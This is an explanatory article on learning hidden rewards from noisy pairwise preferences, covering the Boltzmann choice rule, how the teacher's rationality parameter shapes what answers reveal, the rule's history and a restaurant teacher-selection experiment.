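# Learning a hidden reward from noisy preference answers: what the teacher's rationality parameter does

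## How a learner infers hidden values from pairwise answers

Preference learning is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much people value things from the choices they make between them. The methods are useful when people can say which of two outcomes is better but can't reliably score either one. Psychologists built early versions in the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Food scientists later used the methods for taste tests, and AI developers now use them to train chatbots.

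*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A software agent can pull either of two levers. It pulls one and gets an apple, then pulls the other and gets a banana. The apple is worth 8 points and the banana 2. The agent collects these points but observes only the fruit, so it gives up a turn to ask an expert which fruit is better. The expert picks the apple, and the agent pulls the apple lever from then on.

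The point values here are hidden rewards, the true values of outcomes, which the agent cannot observe and must infer. Freedman and colleagues call them utilities. The agent is called a learner, and whoever answers its questions is called a teacher. A query is a question that asks which of two outcomes the teacher prefers.

If the expert never errs, the learner can tell from one answer which fruit is better, but not by how much. The size of the difference sometimes matters. Suppose one lever always gives a banana, while another gives an apple one time in three and otherwise an empty tray worth 0. The second lever averages about 2.7 points and beats the banana if the apple is worth 8 points, but averages about 1.7 and loses if the apple is worth 5.

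Real teachers make mistakes, or at least disagree. Freedman and colleagues cite three projects that trained language models on human judgments, in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A learner that treats every answer as correct will go wrong on such data, so it needs a model of how answers depend on rewards.

### The choice rule

Most work in the field uses the same model. Let i and j be two outcomes with hidden rewards U(i) and U(j). A Boltzmann-rational teacher prefers i to j with probability

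P(i over j) = exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))]

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β is a number from 0 upward that sets how reliably the teacher picks the better outcome. The name comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used the same exponential form for the probability of finding a system in a state of given energy. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βU(i)) leaves only the reward gap, Δ = U(i) − U(j):

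P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the gap is zero. The probability depends only on the product βΔ. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for several values of βΔ, with the β that produces each value in the fruit example, where the gap is 6 points.

| βΔ | Chance of picking the better outcome | Odds of a correct answer | β, if the gap is 6 |
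|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 403 to 1 | 1 |

A teacher with β = 0 chooses between any two fruits at random, and as β grows without limit, the error rate falls to zero. In between, the teacher makes more errors when the fruits are closer in value. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks the banana over the apple about once in 21 queries, but if a pear is worth 7 points, the same teacher picks it over the apple 38% of the time. Freedman and colleagues think the rule probably works as well as it does in practice because people also make more mistakes when the comparison is harder. They acknowledge that the rule misses much of how people decide.

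Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, uses the rule to learn a reward model from people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model assigns a score to any response. Developers fit it so that the rule makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

### One update by hand

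A learner usually starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible hidden rewards, and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the answer if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the learner knows that the teacher's β is 0.5. The learner thinks the gap in value between the apple and the banana is equally likely to be −2 (the banana is better), +2 or +6. It asks which fruit is better, and the teacher picks the apple.

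| Candidate gap | Belief before | Chance of the answer "apple" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.138 |
| +2 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.374 |
| +6 | 0.333 | 0.953 | 0.318 | 0.488 |

The products sum to 0.651, which is the probability the learner gave to the answer "apple" before it asked. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The learner's confidence that the apple is better has risen from 67% to 86%, and its average estimate of the gap has risen from 2 points to 3.4.

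Now suppose the learner repeats the query and the teacher picks the banana. The same arithmetic, starting from the last column, gives 0.448, 0.448 and 0.103. One vote each way is equally likely under gaps of +2 and −2, so those candidates tie. The gap of +6 has lost most of its probability, because a teacher with β = 0.5 would seldom choose the banana if the apple were that much better. The answers give evidence about the size of a gap as well as its direction, but only because this teacher sometimes errs, since an infallible teacher would answer "apple" every time whether the gap was +2 or +6.

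After a great many answers the learner can skip the candidates and turn the choice rule around:

Δ = (1/β) × ln[P / (1 − P)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and P is the share of answers favoring the apple. If the teacher picks the apple 953 times in 1,000, the logarithm is about 3, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the gap of 6. Freedman and colleagues use this inversion to prove that a learner's estimates converge on the true rewards as the number of queries grows without limit. The proof assumes that the learner knows β and the highest and lowest rewards.

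### What no number of answers can settle

Those assumptions are necessary. If every outcome gains 100 points, the apple is worth 108 and the banana 102, but the gap is still 6. The teacher answers exactly as before, so no query can reveal the change. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes. In the earlier gamble, the empty tray also rises to 100, so the gamble still beats the banana by two thirds of a point.

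The learner also can't determine the scale of the rewards from the teacher's answers. If we double the rewards to 16 and 4 and halve β from 0.5 to 0.25, the gap is now 12, but the product βΔ is still 3, so the teacher still picks the apple 95.3% of the time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, states the general result that choice data identify only the product of β and the reward scale. β therefore has meaning only in the units of the reward. A teacher with β = 50 is nearly infallible when typical gaps are a few points wide, but is right at most 62% of the time if the rewards all lie within a hundredth of a point of one another.

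The hand calculation avoided this problem because the learner treated β as known. If the learner had wrongly assumed β = 1, inverting the rule would have given a gap of 3 points instead of 6. With one teacher and a fixed error in β, every gap is halved, so the learner still ranks outcomes and gambles correctly. The error matters when the learner weighs rewards against something measured in a fixed unit, such as the price of asking another question, or when it pools answers from teachers with different values of β.

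Freedman and colleagues show that the logarithm of a teacher's odds on one query equals β times the size of the gap, so a learner who knows the gap can divide by it to get β. Without knowing the gap, the learner can still find several teachers' relative β values by giving them all the same query. If one teacher picks the apple 95.3% of the time (log odds of 3) and another picks it 73.1% of the time (log odds of 1), the first has three times the β of the second. This assumes that both teachers have the same hidden rewards.

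### Where the rule comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that people who judge the same pair repeatedly do not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression an item makes on an observer fluctuates, and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher at the moment. He spaced his scale so that the impressions of each item follow a normal distribution, and called its standard deviation the item's "discriminal dispersion". In Case V, the simplest version of his model, all items have the same dispersion, which serves as the unit of measurement. If two items are one unit apart, the higher one wins 76% of comparisons.

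Dispersion measures noise, as 1/β does in the Boltzmann rule, but Thurstone's fuller versions give each specimen its own dispersion because an ambiguous specimen produces more scattered impressions than a plain one. A single β treats the noise as a property of the judge that is the same for every pair. For a group of judges, Thurstone considered the normal curve a safe assumption only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

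Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and judge more easily with few samples in front of them. In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and

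P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Setting πᵢ = exp(βU(i)) turns the Bradley–Terry model into the Boltzmann rule. The model has no separate β because the worths absorb it. Multiplying every worth by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, since this is equivalent to adding a constant to every U(i). Bradley and Terry fixed that constant by making the worths sum to 1. Thurstone had earlier fixed it by choosing one specimen as the zero point of his scale.

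Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the model to a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They imply that version 2 should beat version 1 in 83% of comparisons, and tasters chose it in 112 of 140, or 80%. In the terms used above, the fitted βΔ for that pair is about 1.6. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, but the worths imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model.

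In a smaller example from the 1952 paper, two judges each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled answers show almost no difference between diets, so the worths estimated from them describe neither judge. Chance alone would produce this much disagreement between the judges less than 2% of the time, though that figure relies on a large-sample approximation and there were only 30 answers.

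In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule from pairs to larger sets of options. His choice axiom requires that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. If a person picks apples 60% of the time, bananas 30% and cherries 10%, then without cherries they must still pick apples twice as often as bananas, or 67% of the time against 33%. Hamilton and colleagues show that a complete set of choice probabilities satisfies the axiom exactly when each option has a fixed worth and people choose options with probability proportional to their worth. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

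### Which assumptions force the logistic curve

Data seldom show whether Thurstone's normal curve or the logistic curve fits better. Bradley found that the two give very similar results in applications, and Hamilton and colleagues agree. The case for the logistic curve therefore rests largely on convenience and on arguments from principles.

In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed one such principle, that odds should multiply along a chain. If a teacher prefers apples to bananas at 3 to 1 and bananas to cherries at 2 to 1, the odds for apples over cherries should be 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds must then add along every chain, which is possible only if each one is the difference between the two items' scores. The normal curve doesn't satisfy this principle. Suppose the better item wins 84% of the time, or at odds of 5.3 to 1, when the two items are one step apart on a scale. Across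 two such steps, Good's principle gives odds of 28 to 1, but the normal curve gives 43 to 1.

Good's argument shows that each item has a score but, like Luce's, allows that score to be any increasing function of the hidden reward, such as its square root. For a learner to infer reward gaps from the answers, the score must be β times the reward.

Pitis gets there with a stronger assumption. The ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options must depend only on the gap between their values, through a single function that holds for every pair, and the more valuable option must be the more probable. Write ψ(d) for the ratio at gap d. With three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so

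ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, which give the Boltzmann rule. The axioms do not determine the value of β.

The proof needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with two, any increasing function of the gap meets the requirement, including Thurstone's curve. Since queries offer only two outcomes, a learner that relies on the theorem must also assume that the teacher would choose in the same way among three or more, or that odds multiply across separate queries, as Good proposed.

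The assumption looks weakest for longer menus. Pitis imagines eleven equally good chatbot responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Under the rule, a person would pick one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time, although they might well see only two real alternatives and pick each half the time. Pitis offers the axioms as standards for how an artificial agent should choose, not as findings about how people do. Experiments still need to test whether human teachers follow the rule.

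The logistic choice rule can also be derived from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. Pitis cites a 1977 result by John Yellott. If every option's value picks up independent noise of the same kind, and there are three or more options, Luce's axiom holds only when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that approximates the distribution of the largest of many random draws. The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic curve, and β is the inverse of the noise's scale, so a noisier judge has a lower β.

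### Measuring how much an answer is worth

A learner that pays for each query, in money or in lost turns, needs to estimate what an answer will be worth before asking. One measure is mutual information, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty:

Mutual information = H(belief before) − expected H(belief after)

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the fruit example, the learner starts with three equally likely gaps, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. The answer "apple" would leave 1.43 bits and "banana" 1.07. The learner expects these answers with probabilities of 65% and 35%, so the weighted average is 1.30 bits, and the query is expected to reduce uncertainty by 0.28 bits. A query with two possible answers can reduce uncertainty by at most 1 bit on average.

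Fisher information measures how sharply answers pin down a quantity near its true value. Formally it is the average squared rate at which the log probability of an answer changes as the quantity changes. For the reward gap under the Boltzmann rule, with β known, it comes to

Fisher information per answer = β² × P × (1 − P)

With many answers, the variance of the estimated gap between two options' values is approximately 1 / (n × β²P(1 − P)), where n is the number of answers, β is the teacher's rationality parameter, and P is the probability that the teacher picks the higher-valued option. The term β²P(1 − P) is the Fisher information from each answer. If β = 0.5 and the true gap is 2 points, P is 0.731 and each answer contributes 0.049 of information. A hundred answers then give a variance of about 0.20, or a typical error of 0.45 points.

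The two measures suit different situations. Mutual information depends on what the learner already believes, and falls to zero once the learner is certain of the gap. Fisher information depends on the true gap, and stays the same however many answers the learner has already seen. Both vary with β, but raising β does not always increase either one.

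## Two options and one gap: what an answer reveals at each level of rationality

A learner that asks about a single pair of options needs to find out which option is better and by how much, which are the sign and size of the reward gap, Δ. A more rational teacher, with a higher β, always gives more information about the sign. Raising β also gives more information about the size, but only up to a point, and an infallible teacher's answers give no information about the size.

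### Which option is better

Suppose the learner knows that two options are 1 point apart but not which is ahead, so Δ is +1 or −1 with equal odds. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. The teacher picks the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). Whichever option the teacher picks, the learner then believes with probability p that it is the better one. The expected reduction in uncertainty is

Information about the sign = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

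The last column of the table shows how many answers are needed for a majority vote to pick the better option at least 95% of the time.

| β | Chance of a wrong answer | Information about the sign (bits) | Answers for a 95% reliable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.04 | about 45 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.16 | 11 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 0.59 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.999 | 1 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of answers a learner needs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, whatever method it uses, a learner needs a number of answers at least proportional to 1/(β²δ²) to tell a gap of +δ from a gap of −δ with a fixed reliability.

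More rationality can't hurt here, because a learner with a β = 5 teacher could simulate a β = 1 teacher's answers by reversing each answer it gets with a probability of about 27%. It could therefore learn anything from the β = 5 teacher that it could learn from the β = 1 teacher. But the learner can calculate the 27% only because it knows that the options are 1 point apart. If it didn't know the gap, it wouldn't know how often a β = 1 teacher would err, so it couldn't simulate one.

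### By how much

Now suppose the learner knows β and knows which option is better, but not the size of the gap. The only evidence is how often the teacher errs. The Fisher information in one answer follows from the choice rule in two steps. If the gap grows slightly, the log probability of a correct answer rises at the rate β(1 − p), and the log probability of a wrong answer falls at the rate βp. Squaring these rates and averaging them over the two possible answers gives

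p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

The next table evaluates this for a true gap of 1 point. It also gives how many answers the learner needs for a standard error of 0.1 points, and how many of those answers we should expect to be mistakes.

| β | Fisher information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 | Mistakes expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | about 1,700 | 640 |
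| 1 | 0.197 | about 510 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 0.439 | about 230 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.166 | about 600 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | about 22,000 | 1 |

The teacher with β = 10 is almost perfect for finding the sign of the gap and by far the worst of the five for finding its size. As β rises, one factor in the formula grows and the other shrinks. At β = 0.5, widening the gap from 1 point to 1.1 lowers the error rate only from 37.8% to 36.6%, which is hard to detect among so many random errors. At β = 10, the same widening cuts the error rate by more than half, but errors are so rare (one answer in 22,000 falling to one in 60,000) that the learner needs a very large number of answers to detect the change.

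Even 22,000 is optimistic, because the variance formula assumes a sample large enough to contain many mistakes. When only one mistake is expected, there is a 37% chance of seeing none, and then the best-fitting gap is infinite.

To find the best β, write x for βΔ, which makes the information x²p(1 − p)/Δ². As x grows, the logarithm of x² rises at the rate 2/x, and the logarithm of p(1 − p) falls at the rate 2p − 1. The information peaks where these rates are equal:

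x(2p − 1) = 2

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, where the teacher errs about 8% of the time. The best β is therefore 2.4 divided by the gap. This gives 0.4 for the 6-point gap between the apple and the banana, and 4.8 for a half-point gap. At that β, the information is 0.439/Δ², so a learner with the ideal teacher needs about 230 answers to measure any gap to within 10% of its size.

To choose the ideal teacher, a learner must already have a rough idea of the gap it is trying to learn. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, handle this by choosing a teacher before each query, based on the learner's current belief.

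A learner with only one teacher can instead choose which pairs of options to ask about. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) studies reward models that score an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. The information an answer gives about the weights depends on p(1 − p) and on the square of the difference in features between the two outcomes. With a single feature, this information has the same form as before, and the best pair is again one that the teacher gets wrong about 8% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

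### One mistake and two candidate gaps

Fisher information describes what happens over many answers, but the same trade-off appears in a single update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher has β = 1, and the learner knows the apple is better than the pear but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 points.

The chance that this teacher wrongly picks the pear is 37.8% if the gap is 0.5 and 11.9% if it is 2. If the teacher does pick the pear, the learner's belief in the small gap rises from 50% to

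0.378 / (0.378 + 0.119) = 76%

If the teacher picks the apple, belief in the small gap falls to 41%. Correct answers shift the belief less than wrong ones because they are likely with either gap. If the teacher never made errors, the answers would leave the belief at 50%.

In this problem, an answer from the β = 1 teacher gives the learner 0.067 bits of information on average. This average peaks at about 0.108 bits near β = 2 and falls to 0.003 bits at β = 10. A mistake by the β = 10 teacher would be nearly conclusive evidence that the gap is small, since it is millions of times more likely under the small gap than under the large one. But the learner expects such a mistake only about once in 300 answers.

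### When mistakes carry no information about size

These calculations depend on the teacher making more mistakes when the gap is small. A teacher who presses the wrong button 8% of the time, whatever the options, has the same error rate as the ideal teacher above. But a mistake is then equally likely under both candidate gaps, so it leaves the learner's belief at 50%.

Slips like these do the most damage when the teacher is otherwise very rational. Suppose the β = 10 teacher answers one query in 20 by flipping a coin. It then answers wrongly 3.1% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 2.5% of the time if the gap is 2. A wrong answer raises belief in the small gap only to 56%, because most of this teacher's mistakes are slips. A learner that didn't allow for slips would become almost certain of the small gap on the same evidence.

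Conversely, people sometimes make no mistakes even though the gap is small. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, notes that people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, and regards this as a major limitation of models in which choice depends only on the gap. For example, almost nobody would choose $10 over $11. A learner using the Boltzmann rule would infer from the lack of errors that the extra dollar was worth a great deal.

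The learner also needs to know β, since answers about one pair reveal only the product βΔ. Xing, who interprets β as the attention a person gives to a comparison, expresses this in terms of Fisher information. When Δ and β are both unknown, the information in an answer is a matrix:

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | p(1 − p)β² | p(1 − p)βΔ |
| **β** | p(1 − p)βΔ | p(1 − p)Δ² |

The determinant of this matrix is zero and stays zero however many answers about the same pair the learner adds, so these answers alone cannot separate Δ from β.

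### Comparing gaps without knowing β

With more than two options, a learner that doesn't know β can still find out how large one gap is relative to another. The economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions for this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Debreu did not assume the logistic curve, or any particular curve. The theorem starts from the probabilities P(a over b) with which a person chooses each option from each pair. It gives conditions under which the options have utilities u such that

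P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

so that a more lopsided split of answers always means a larger gap.

Ryan sets out the two conditions. The quadruple condition requires that P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d). It mirrors the arithmetic fact that if a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d, then a exceeds c by at least as much as b exceeds d. Solvability requires a rich set of options. If a person chooses a over b 90% of the time and a over c 60% of the time, then for every percentage in between there must be an option that loses to a that often.

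Davidson and Marschak described Debreu's result the same year in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), and pointed out that the resulting utilities are unique up to a linear transformation. The learner can choose the zero point and the unit, and the choice probabilities determine everything else.

They also define a "stochastic midpoint", which a learner could use to build the scale. If the apple is set to 1 and the banana to 0, a fruit that loses to the apple exactly as often as it beats the banana must lie halfway between them, at 0.5. With the values used earlier, that fruit is worth 5 points, and a teacher with β = 0.5 would prefer the apple to it 82% of the time and prefer it to the banana equally often. A teacher with a different β would give different percentages but the same midpoint. The learner can then find the midpoints at 0.25 and 0.75, and continue until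 the scale is as fine as needed.

The quadruple condition excludes the teacher whose only errors are slips. That teacher would choose the apple over the banana, the pear over the banana, and the apple over the pear, each 92% of the time. Under the condition, the equal percentages against the banana mean that the apple and the pear are equally good, so the teacher should choose each of them half the time when offered both.

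Noise that depends on the gap is not always enough either. In an example of Ryan's, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly with the gap until it reaches 75%, then stays there. This teacher makes many mistakes, but any two gaps beyond that point produce the same 75%, so the learner can't tell which is larger.

An errorless teacher presents an extreme version of the same problem. Davidson and Marschak consider someone who always takes 6 cents over 5 and always takes a much larger sum over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal gaps, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum, which they call "intuitively absurd". They quote an adage from the psychology of perception that differences noticed equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Their theory assumes that no choice probability is exactly 0 or 1.

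### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what a learner could still not know even after an unlimited number of answers. Their outcomes are trajectories, sequences of steps an agent takes through an environment. Each step has a hidden reward, and a trajectory's value is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. The learner tries to infer the reward of every step. The table gives the paper's results, excluding steps that can never occur.

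| What the teacher compares | Errors | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of any length, from any starting point | Boltzmann, β known | Nothing |
| Complete trajectories | Boltzmann, β known | Shaping |
| Trajectories of any length, from any starting point | None | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and signs |
| Complete trajectories | None | At least the scale and shaping |
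| Lotteries over complete trajectories | None | The scale and shaping |

Shaping means adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracting it when the agent leaves, adjusted for discounting. If applied consistently, shaping changes the value of every complete trajectory by the same amount, so it can't be detected by comparing them.

The table shows that noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than errorless ones. Skalse and colleagues explain that Boltzmann errors reveal "cardinal information", meaning the sizes of differences, whereas errorless answers reveal only an order. They caution that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes. They also note that it assumes unlimited data, so that the learner sees every pair often enough to know the exact percentage of answers that favor each option. At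 β = 10 and a gap of 1 point, that would take tens of thousands of answers per pair.

Debreu's theorem weakens the first caveat. If the noise meets the two conditions, the learner can rank gaps by size and build a scale from midpoints, even if the curve isn't logistic. But the learner needs the exact curve and the value of β to state a gap in points.

Skalse and colleagues also find that, unlike most other common kinds of data, errorless comparisons are too ambiguous to determine the best course of action in an environment that involves chance. The earlier gamble, with a one-in-three chance of an apple, is an example.

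### Learning sizes from teachers who don't err

The learner could simply ask about the gamble. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, explain how choices between lotteries reveal the sizes of gaps. Suppose a person prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between x and y, and values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

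Rearranging the terms gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

so one errorless answer shows which of two gaps is larger.

A learner can measure a gap quickly by varying the odds of a gamble. Suppose it wants to place the pear, worth 7 points, on a scale from the banana (2) to the apple (8). It first offers the teacher either a pear for certain or a coin toss between an apple and a banana. The coin toss is worth 5 points on average, so the teacher takes the pear, which places the pear in the upper half of the scale. Each later gamble halves the remaining range, so the next two offer a 75% and then an 87.5% chance of the apple. Seven answers place the pear to within 1% of the distance between the banana and the apple, whereas measuring a gap to within 10% from mistakes alone took about 230 answers, even with the ideal teacher. As with midpoints, the learner finds a position on the scale but not how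 many points the scale covers.

Lotteries reveal sizes because they make the teacher compare sums, and other questions can do the same. If a person prefers one apple to three bananas but prefers five bananas to the apple, the apple is worth between three and five bananas. This works only if each banana is worth the same. Skalse and colleagues assume that rewards add up this way, apart from discounting, so error-free comparisons of trajectories can sometimes determine rewards up to their scale.

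Baccelli and Mongin describe a similar proposal from 1955 by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. They imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer, and who can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which trade is the greater improvement. Ten years later, Suppes and Luce wrote that they knew of no experiments that had used this method to measure differences in utility.

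Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reprinted in 1983) uses a single geometrical theorem to derive utilities from lotteries, from noisy choices and from options made up of independent parts. The theorem is about when three families of curves can be straightened into three families of parallel lines.

Lottery questions replace assumptions about errors with assumptions about how people treat risk. As Baccelli and Mongin stress, the scale is unique only if people value lotteries at their average. If all the values are positive, squaring every lottery's average value would describe the same choices but give different gaps. Some economists have doubted that utilities inferred from gambles measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. That doubt matters less for a learner that will itself act by averaging over uncertain outcomes, because it needs to get only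 the averages right.

People may also misjudge probabilities, or like one side of a coin better than the other. Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel met the second problem in an experiment published in 1957. They needed an event that their subjects would treat as having a 50% chance, but the subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die showed an odd or an even number. The researchers eventually used a die with the meaningless syllables "ZEJ" and "ZOJ" on its faces, and offered gambles worth a few cents. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the data did not settle whether people value gambles at their average utility.

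People also make errors when they answer lottery questions. Ryan describes an experiment by Ulrich Schmidt and Tibor Neugebauer in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. They often changed their answers, even though they could say they were indifferent. The halving method is especially vulnerable to such errors because each question brings the lottery closer in value to the pear. A Boltzmann-rational teacher's answers would become nearly random as the learner neared the pear's value, and one early mistake would send the search into the wrong half of the scale.

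## Choosing among 21 teachers: the restaurant experiment

The best β depends on the gap the learner is trying to measure, so the best teacher to ask can change as the learner's belief changes. Barnett and colleagues use this in a procedure for choosing teachers. Their learner has a list of teachers and knows each one's β. It draws two items at random, works out whose answer would improve its belief most, asks that teacher, updates by Bayes' rule and repeats. They tested the procedure in a simulation where the learner learns what people value in restaurants.

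### Rewards built from features

Each restaurant has three features: cleanliness from 1 to 10, spiciness from 1 to 10, and whether it is vegan-friendly (1 or 0). Its hidden reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = w₁ × cleanliness + w₂ × vegan + w₃ × spiciness

The learner knows the features and must infer their three weights. Suppose the true weights are 5 for cleanliness, 4 for vegan food and −2 for spiciness. A restaurant with cleanliness 8, no vegan food and spiciness 3 is worth 34 points. A vegan-friendly one with cleanliness 6 and spiciness 7 is worth 20. With this 14-point gap, a teacher with β = 0.2 would pick the worse restaurant about 6% of the time.

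Because the weights apply to every restaurant, an answer about one pair also carries information about the others.

### The greedy rule

Barnett and colleagues measure the error of a belief in two ways. The squared error is the average squared distance between the candidate weights and the true weights w*, with each candidate counted in proportion to its probability. The log loss is −log Q(w*), where Q(w*) is the probability of w* under the belief.

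The learner can't calculate either error because it doesn't know the true weights, but it can calculate the expected error. For each teacher, it treats each candidate in turn as the true weights, works out how likely each answer would be and how wrong its updated belief would be, and averages the results. It then asks the teacher with the lowest average. This rule is called greedy because it considers only the next answer.

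The expected squared error is twice the expected variance of the belief after the answer, and the expected log loss is that belief's expected entropy. The teacher with the lowest expected log loss is therefore also the one with the highest mutual information.

Suppose two restaurants are identical except that one is a point cleaner, so the gap equals the weight on cleanliness. As in the earlier fruit example, the learner assigns equal probability to gaps of −2, +2 and +6. The table gives the expected errors after one answer, with log loss in bits. The last two columns give the results for a learner that has ruled out −2.

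| Teacher | Squared error (−2, +2 or +6) | Log loss | Squared error (+2 or +6) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | 21.3 | 1.58 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.2 | 19.4 | 1.52 | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.0 | 1.30 | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| β = 1 | 9.0 | 1.03 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| β = 4 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 1.00 |

The learner starts with the β = 4 teacher, who will almost certainly settle whether cleanliness is good or bad. If this teacher prefers the cleaner restaurant, only +2 and +6 remain plausible. The teacher would almost never err in either case, so the learner would gain almost nothing from asking again. The learner therefore turns to the β = 0.5 teacher, who errs 27% of the time if the gap is 2 and 5% if it is 6.

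### Why not volume removal?

Robotics researchers had already developed a score for choosing questions, called volume removal. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated car how to drive. Before the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. In the first update shown earlier, these probabilities summed to 0.651, so the answer removed 0.349.

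Barnett and colleagues object that a higher β removes more volume without necessarily making the belief more accurate. The objection holds for the version of volume removal in Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, which they cite. To save computing time, that version leaves a candidate's probability unchanged if the candidate is consistent with the answer, and multiplies it by exp(−β|Δ|) otherwise. The score is the volume removed by whichever answer would remove less.

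Suppose the learner gives 1% probability to a gap of −2 and splits the rest evenly between +2 and +6. The answer that removes less volume is the expected one, that the cleaner restaurant is better. It removes 0.6% of the volume if the β = 0.5 teacher gives it and 1.0% if the β = 4 teacher does, so the β = 4 teacher scores higher. But the expected squared error is lower after asking the β = 0.5 teacher, at 7.7 rather than 7.9. The score doesn't reflect this advantage because it treats +2 and +6 alike when the answer agrees with both.

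With exact probabilities, the score fails in the opposite direction. The volumes removed by the two possible answers then add up to 1, so the smaller can't exceed one half. A teacher with β = 0 reaches that maximum on every question, because each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate. A learner using the exact score would therefore choose this teacher, whose answers are random. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved the equivalent result for questions in *Asking Easy Questions*, showing that asking someone to compare an option with itself removes as much volume as any question can.

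### The best β for different beliefs

Barnett and colleagues mapped the most informative β for normally distributed beliefs with different centers and widths. A higher β is more informative when the belief is centered at zero, so that either option could be better, or when the belief is wide. A lower β is best when the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, and over part of the map the best value is about 1.

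The table gives a few points on such a map. It shows how much one answer is expected to reduce the variance of the learner's belief about a gap, if that belief starts with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Center of the belief | Teacher with β = 1 | Errorless teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 64% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
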